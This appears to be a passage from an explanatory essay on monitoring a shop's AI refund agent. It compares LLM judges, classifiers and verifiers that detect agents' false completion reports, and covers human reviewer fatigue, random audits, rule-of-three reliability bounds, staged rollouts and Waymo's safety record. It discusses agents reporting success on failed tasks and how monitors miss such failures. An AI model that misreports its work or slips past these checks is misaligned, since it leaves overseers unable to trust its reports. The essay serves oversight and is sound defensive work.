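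When given the policy document, GPT-5.6 Sol caught nearly every bad run but also flagged almost three-quarters of the correct ones. At that rate it would flag roughly 700 of the shop's 1,000 runs, so its flags would be little help in choosing 100 for people to inspect.

Other recent judges also flag many successful runs. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), judges from the GPT-6 family flagged 8 of 10 successful runs, while one human annotator flagged none and another flagged one. On software tasks in Rahman and colleagues' collection, GPT-5.5 flagged 82 percent of the faulty runs, but its precision of 61 percent implies that it also flagged about 55 percent of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 instead missed 68 percent of the faulty runs. None of the six judges in that test found the first mistake in more than a third of the faulty coding or computer-use runs,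 so a reviewer can't safely skip to the step that a judge names.

The same researchers trained a small model, Scout, on human labels of individual steps. When Scout chose the best of an agent's several attempts at each task, success on one benchmark rose from 81.8 to 90.2 percent. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose, it rose to 84.3 percent. The result suggests that good labels can matter more than the size of the judging model, although choosing between attempts at one task differs from ranking a day's unrelated runs.

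How well judges detect a failure also depends on its kind. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges on 292 runs by web agents. They reliably recognised needless repetition, with F1 scores of 84 to 90 percent, but the judges that write out their verdicts scored only 27 to 34 percent on unintended side effects.

### Testing a judge before relying on it

A judge's recall can be misleading on its own. Mohammadi compared each run containing a planted fault with the same run before the fault was added. One judge received only the customer's request and the agent's reply. For four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34 and 76 percent of the faulty runs, but it flagged the clean versions exactly as often, so it had not detected the faults. When the same model received every step and an instruction to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100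 clean runs.

The second result didn't hold for an agent's own mistakes. The rules and an outcome check marked 13 of 60 runs by a real model as failures, and a judge with the same instruction flagged only 6 of those 13. A company should therefore test a judge on its own agent's failures and on a similar set of successful runs.

Giving the judge more evidence seems to help more than giving it a stronger model. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that inspects files, databases and the current screen after an agent has finished. It rejected about 80 percent of false completion reports. On scientific software, it wrongly passed 5.4 percent of failed runs, compared with 24.8 percent for an ordinary judge. On hard recorded runs, a stronger model raised the verifier's accuracy by 2.7 percentage points and changed that of two other judges by less than one point.

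This verifier can also return no verdict, as it did for 18 to 30 percent of runs in the three environments tested. Those runs are an obvious place for people to start inspecting.

### Why checking reports goes better

In the program that Yang and colleagues built to check agents' reports, GPT-6 Astra caught 87 percent of unfaithful claims. It did far better than the models in Advani's study, partly because it is much newer. In Im's tests, agreement with people about whether the agent had handled the task correctly rose from 60 percent for GPT-4.1 mini to 74 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

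The tasks differ as well. The trace given to Yang and colleagues' program contained enough information to settle every claim in the test. A judge on tau2-bench has to work out what the final database should contain, often by applying a long policy. If the shop's agent refunds the wrong order and accurately reports that order's number, its report is faithful even though the task has failed, and the trace may contain no sign of the failure.

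The instructions matter too, since the same model did much worse without a list of categories to check. Nobody has separated these causes, which would require running one new model on both tasks. Until then, the shop would do best to ask its judge narrow questions it can answer from the trace, such as whether the promised arrival date appears in any tool result.

### When failures become rare

If people inspect the 10 percent of runs that Advani's classifier scores highest, those runs will include 72 percent of the false successes, and half of the runs they inspect will be false successes. In 1,000 runs with about 70 false successes, people would inspect 100 runs, including about 50 of the false successes, and the other 20 or so would go uninspected.

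The AUROC values are a better comparison of the classifier and the best judge than the study's claim that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes for the same amount of review. That claim is unfair to the judge because the published figures imply that about 45 percent of the runs in its test were false successes, so even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of the runs could have caught only 22 percent of the false successes. The classifier's 72 percent is also consistent with the test on tasks it had trained on, where its AUROC was 0.94, so it would probably catch fewer on unfamiliar tasks.

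The precision of the flags depends on how common failures are:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of runs that are false successes, r is the recall, and f is the share of good runs that the classifier flags. For the 100 flags, r is 0.72 and f is about 0.054. If the shop improves its agent until only 7 runs in 1,000 are false successes but keeps the same classifier, precision falls from 50 percent to about 9 percent. The table shows this drop for three thresholds from the study.

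| Threshold | 70 false successes in 1,000 runs | 7 false successes in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 flags, 36 correct | 19 flags, 4 correct |
| Middle | 100 flags, 50 correct | 58 flags, 5 correct |
| Loose | 200 flags, 62 correct | 154 flags, 6 correct |

At the middle threshold, the staff used to spend 12 minutes inspecting runs for each false success they found. Now they spend 70 minutes, and more than nine out of ten flags are false alarms. This can lead to alarm fatigue, in which people who have dealt with many false alarms begin to ignore alarms or dismiss them after a glance. The classifier's recall is still 72 percent, but the staff will catch fewer false successes if they stop reading the flagged runs carefully.

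With the better agent, the shop should shorten its list to about 19 flagged runs. An inspection still costs $6 and a catch saves $120, so inspecting breaks even when one run in 20 is bad. Moving from the strict to the middle threshold adds about 40 inspections but only one or two catches, which is below that rate. This assumes the remaining failures are as easy to spot as the old ones, which is optimistic if the shop fixed the obvious ones first.

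### People who supervise mostly correct work

In visual search experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40 percent or more of the targets when these appear in a tenth of cases or fewer. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people detect fewer targets when 2 percent of images contain one than when half do, and decide faster that there is nothing to find. Targets are similarly rare in a review list with a precision of 9 percent, but reading an agent's run takes minutes, while these searches take seconds, so the exact rates probably don't carry over.

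In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking an agent that works in a web browser. In one session, the agent's log listed three items added to a food order, and the participant believed it although only two had been added. The researchers then designed an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, much as plausible activity misled the model judges. Each of the three studies had only 12 participants, so the results are tentative.

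*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) cites an older review of automation research, which similarly found that people pay less attention to tasks a machine is handling. The silent approvals in code review might have a similar cause, though the records aren't enough to establish this.

Mixing known cases into the work can help people miss fewer rare targets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and a tenth of the displays contained a T. The students missed fewer Ts when the researchers added 50 extra displays, either in a block or scattered through the task, and told them after each one whether it had contained a T. With two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often each kind appeared in the extra displays. Airport security similarly projects images of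 fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags.

The shop could put a few old failed runs into each day's list and tell the reviewer afterwards which ones they were. That would also show how many failures each reviewer misses. The examples would have to vary and include recent kinds of failure, because a reviewer who practises only on duplicate refunds may get no better at noticing a false promise about delivery.

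### Inspecting runs that nothing flagged

If people inspect only the flagged runs, the shop will never learn about the 20 false successes among the other 900. Its records will show 50 failures, and it won't be able to tell whether the classifier missed 20 or 200. Retraining on those records makes the problem worse, since the new classifier learns mainly from failures the old one could already find. A new kind of failure, such as an unwanted gift card, may keep getting low scores and never be inspected.

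Staff should therefore inspect some unflagged runs chosen at random. If they inspect 20 of the 900, there is a 64 percent chance that they find no failures, so finding none on one day is weak evidence that there were none. With 100 inspections over a week of similar days, that chance falls to about 10 percent.

By inspecting a random sample, the shop learns what its ranking misses, but it finds fewer false successes overall. At the original failure rate, the 50 lowest-ranked of the 100 flagged runs contain about 14 false successes. If the shop moved 20 inspections from the bottom of the list to a random sample, it would miss five or six of these and find about one every two days in the sample.

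The reviewer shouldn't know which runs came from the random sample, because she may read a run more quickly if she knows it wasn't flagged. She also needs the ledger and the customer's messages, since a false success that no program flagged is likely to have a convincing final message.

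## Estimating reliability from monitoring data

The refund agent might complete 30,000 runs in a month, at 1,000 a day, with no recorded failures. The observed failure rate would be zero, but that is not a credible estimate of the true rate. An upper bound on the true rate, calculated from the same record, would be more useful.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that a run fails, and suppose that runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the probability for another. The probability that n runs all succeed is then (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record has only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

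(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 30,000 clean runs the bound is 1 in 10,000, though the true rate may be far lower. One recorded failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1 in 6,300.

Whether 1 in 10,000 is good enough depends on the failure. At that rate, duplicate refunds of $120 cost the shop about a cent per run. If the failure is deleting the customer database, the same bound allows one deletion every ten days.

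### Failures that the monitor misses

The 3/n bound assumes that the shop learns of every failure. If people inspect only the runs that a classifier flags, and its recall is r, the probability that a run produces a recorded failure is r × p, so the bound becomes

p ≤ 3 / (r × n)

With the 72 percent recall from Advani's benchmark study, 30,000 clean runs support a bound of about 1 in 7,200, but with 10 percent recall they support a bound of only 1 in 1,000.

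To find r, somebody has to audit runs that nothing flagged. Take an earlier month, when the agent was worse. The classifier flagged 3,000 of 30,000 runs, and people found 1,500 failures among them. They also read 600 of the other 27,000 runs, chosen at random, and found 13 failures. Scaled up, that gives

missed failures ≈ 27,000 × 13/600 = 585

recall ≈ 1,500 / (1,500 + 585) = 72 percent

and a failure rate of about 7 percent. But 13 is a small number. The 95 percent interval for the missed failures runs from roughly 310 to 990, which puts the recall anywhere between 60 and 83 percent. At the low end, the bound for the clean month weakens to 1 in 6,000. Reading 600 runs takes 60 hours at six minutes each, and halving the width of the interval would take about four times as long.

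The readers make mistakes too. If they overlook a fifth of the failures in both groups, the recall estimate stays the same, but the true failure rate is 8.7 percent instead of 7.

A harder problem is that the shop measured recall in the bad month but applies it to the good one. If the shop improved its agent by fixing the failures the classifier caught, the remaining failures will mostly be ones the classifier misses. The good month's audit is too small to settle this. It found no failures in 600 unflagged runs, so the rule of three only bounds their failure rate at 1 in 200. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 without assuming a recall would mean reading all 30,000 runs, which would take 3,000 hours.

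### How far testing can go

Engineers who build aircraft software ran into these limits decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so waiting for one failure would take about 1.14 million years with a single copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

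Agents are easier to test than flight controls because they handle separate requests, and a company can run many copies in parallel. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that a system that receives one input a month could be tested in only 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. But they add that somebody must also check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. Bounding the refund agent's failure rate at one in a million requires 3 million runs without a failure. If no program can check those runs, reading them at six minutes each would take 300,000 hours.

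Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask how long a clean record is likely to continue. If all failure rates λ are equally plausible beforehand, then after a failure-free period t₀ the probability of surviving a further period t is

∫ t₀ e^(−λt₀) × e^(−λt) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where the integral runs over all rates from zero upwards. Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half. After 30,000 clean runs, then, there is an even chance that the next 30,000 will include a failure, though the next 1,000 have about a 97 percent chance of being clean. Anyone who expects much better has to bring other evidence, such as a proof about the software that handles approvals.

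Fixing each failure as it appears improves reliability less and less, because the common faults show up first. Littlewood and Strigini analyse test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock did similar arithmetic for driverless cars when Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. They used the 2013 rates for American drivers, which were 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

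| What the miles should establish, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

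The 275 million miles also come from the rule of three, and 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover them. The second row is based on the number of failures needed for a given precision, (1.96/0.2)² = 96. This number is the same however rare failures are, so a more reliable agent takes longer to measure. An agent that fails in 7 percent of its runs produces 96 failures in about 1,400 runs. One that fails once in 10,000 runs needs 960,000, which would take more than two and a half years at the shop's pace.

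Measuring reliability can still be useful despite these results. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that it is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. A shop can easily collect enough data to support a bound of 1 in 1,000 on wrong refunds. For a failure that would ruin the company, no practical number of failure-free runs is enough, and it is better to remove the agent's permission to take the action that could cause it.

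### When past runs stop counting

All these calculations assume that future runs will resemble past ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a reliability figure applies to a product in a particular environment and can't be relied on in another. If only 300 of the 30,000 clean runs involved refunds above $1,000, the bound for those refunds is 1 in 100. When the shop starts selling expensive furniture, that weaker bound is the relevant one.

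Runs by copies of one model are also less independent than they seem. Suppose the 30,000 runs fall into groups of 100 that share a situation, such as the same product with the same return rule. A rough correction from survey statistics replaces n with

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the group size and ρ is the correlation within a group. It is 0 if the runs in a group fail independently, and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. With ρ = 0.1, the 30,000 runs are worth about 2,750 and the bound is 1 in 920. With ρ = 1 they are worth 300, and the bound is 1 in 100.

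Correlation also changes how failures are spread over time. An average of 1 in 10,000 could mean one wrong refund every ten days, or none for ten years and then 365 in a single day. Staff can easily correct an occasional wrong refund, but 365 in a day could empty the shop's account before anyone reacts.

Using a different model as a second check doesn't guarantee independence either. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, in which versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that an input that makes one version fail is probably hard, and so more likely to make the others fail. If an agent and its checker each fail on 1 percent of requests, the shop therefore can't multiply the two rates to get a joint rate of 1 in 10,000, and has to count the joint failures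 instead.

An update weakens the link to the old record even if its purpose is to fix a fault. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fix can introduce a new fault of any severity, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in the fix is to run the software for a long time without a failure from it. A sensible policy for the shop would be:

- Restart the count after a change to the model, the prompt, the tools or the agent's permissions.
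- Restart it when the return policy changes, because some actions that used to be correct may now be wrong.
- Measure the recall again after a change to the monitor.
- Keep the count for a failure that separate software prevents, such as a second payment, if that software and its inputs haven't changed.

This policy limits how reliable the shop can claim its agent is. If it updates the agent every month, no version completes more than about 30,000 runs, so the bound never falls below 1 in 10,000. With weekly updates, the bound stays above 1 in 2,400.

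A history of harmless updates is only weak evidence that the next one will be harmless. For a development method that has succeeded n times out of n, Littlewood and Strigini put the expected probability of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), assuming no prior knowledge. By that formula, after eight harmless updates, the ninth still has a 10 percent chance of doing damage.

### Detecting drift and introducing new versions

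Drift is a gradual change in the agent's tasks or behaviour. When failures are rare, counting them is a slow way to detect drift. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the shop expects three failures a month. If the rate doubles, it expects six, but even at the old rate there is an 8 percent chance of six or more in a month.

Flags are more frequent, so they reveal changes sooner. If the classifier normally flags about 100 of 1,000 runs a day, the number will rarely exceed 130 by chance. The shop can also track the mix of requests, the length of runs and the share of tool calls that return errors. A change in any of these is a reason to inspect more runs, though it may be harmless. A new kind of failure may leave all of them unchanged, so the random audit has to continue.

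Rerunning a fixed set of old tasks in a test environment every day helps to locate the cause of a rise in flags. If the agent starts failing tasks it used to complete, the model, the prompt or a tool has probably changed, perhaps because the supplier updated the model without notice. If the agent still completes the old tasks but flags increase in live use, the customers' requests have probably changed.

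A staged rollout limits the damage from a bad update. The shop sends a small random share of requests to the new version, checks every result, and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. With 30 days at each stage, the figures would be:

| Share of requests | Clean runs by the end of the stage | 95% upper bound | Failures the bound still allows in the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 1 in 100 | 30 |
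| 10% | 3,300 | 1 in 1,100 | 27 |
| 100% | 33,300 | 1 in 11,100 | 3 a month |

The assignment has to be random because a version that receives only easy requests will seem better than it is. The first stage is good at revealing common faults. If the new version fails once in 20 runs, a failure has a 99 percent chance of appearing within nine days. But a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs has only a 3 percent chance of appearing during the whole first stage.

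### What driverless cars add

Driverless taxis have one of the best safety records compiled for an autonomous system. Waymo, the largest American operator, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82 percent fewer, or about 180 crashes instead of more than 1,000. With 180 crashes, the random error in Waymo's rate is about 15 percent either way, far too little to explain the difference.

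The comparison works because crashes are easy to count. The cars' sensors record them, the people involved usually notice, and US rules require the company to report them, including minor ones. The number of miles driven is also known. For human drivers, crash counts come from police reports and mileage comes from public estimates.

Police records miss about 32 percent of injury crashes, so Waymo corrects the human rate, much as the shop divides by its monitor's recall. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would still be about 74 percent, so the finding of a large reduction doesn't depend on the exact figure for unreported crashes.

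An average can still hide differences between places. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that an independent study of about 50 million Waymo miles up to 2024 found a police-reportable crash rate 68 percent lower than human drivers' overall, but higher than theirs in Austin. Waymo's newer figures show 84 percent fewer injury crashes in Austin, but they cover a different period and kind of crash. Waymo also pools data from many software versions, because separating them would leave too few crashes for each. The company says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths.

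The published comparison covers only surface streets, but the 2026 incidents happened on freeways. Waymo stopped freeway driving in May after several cars entered sections closed for construction (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). It updated the software to handle closures better, and the cars returned to freeways at the end of July (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

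On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction zone on Highway 101, and that another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The regulator noted that the construction incident happened despite the earlier corrections. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other markets.

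None of this contradicts the 82 percent. The incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they wouldn't have added to the count of injury crashes even if it had included freeways. Reliability at lane closures should also be measured per closure the updated cars passed rather than per mile, because a car can drive many miles without meeting one. If the cars had handled 300 closures without an error, the rule of three would still allow a failure rate as high as one in 100. The three cars that entered the same construction zone ran similar software, so their errors may come from one fault rather than three independent failures.

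The refund agent could have the same weakness. If the payments service went down only twice in a month, that month's correct refunds provide little evidence about what the agent does during an outage. The shop should count such situations separately and create more of them in a test environment, where it can simulate 300 outages in an afternoon.

### Which agent tasks are as countable as crashes

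Failures can be counted like crashes if people agree on what counts as a failure, each failure leaves a record that doesn't depend on the agent's report, and someone knows how many opportunities for failure there were. Comparing agents with people also requires similar records of people's work.

| Failure | Record of it | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The customer gets two refunds for one return | The payments ledger and the warehouse's records | Refunds by employees, in the same ledger |
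| A parcel goes to the wrong address | Returned parcels and complaints, with some cases missing | The same records from before the agent |
| The shop charges the wrong shipping fee | The orders, once somebody has settled the rule | Errors after earlier changes by people, if the old orders survive |
| A patch makes the code harder to maintain | None that is reliable, since reverts miss most such problems | None |
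| An email misstates the return policy | The email itself, but somebody has to read it | Usually none, because few shops audit employees' emails |

For duplicate refunds, the shop can do what Waymo does, and may have better data, because a ledger should contain every payment. The shop would count duplicates per 10,000 returns handled by the agent and by employees, and compare the two rates for similar kinds of returns.

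People have to create the data for the emails by reading a random sample. They also need a written definition of an error, since two readers may disagree about whether "your refund will arrive shortly" is false when the refund takes ten days. If they read 600 of the agent's emails and find no errors, the bound on its error rate is 1 in 200. To compare that with the employees' record, they would have to read a sample of the employees' emails using the same definition, without knowing who wrote each email.
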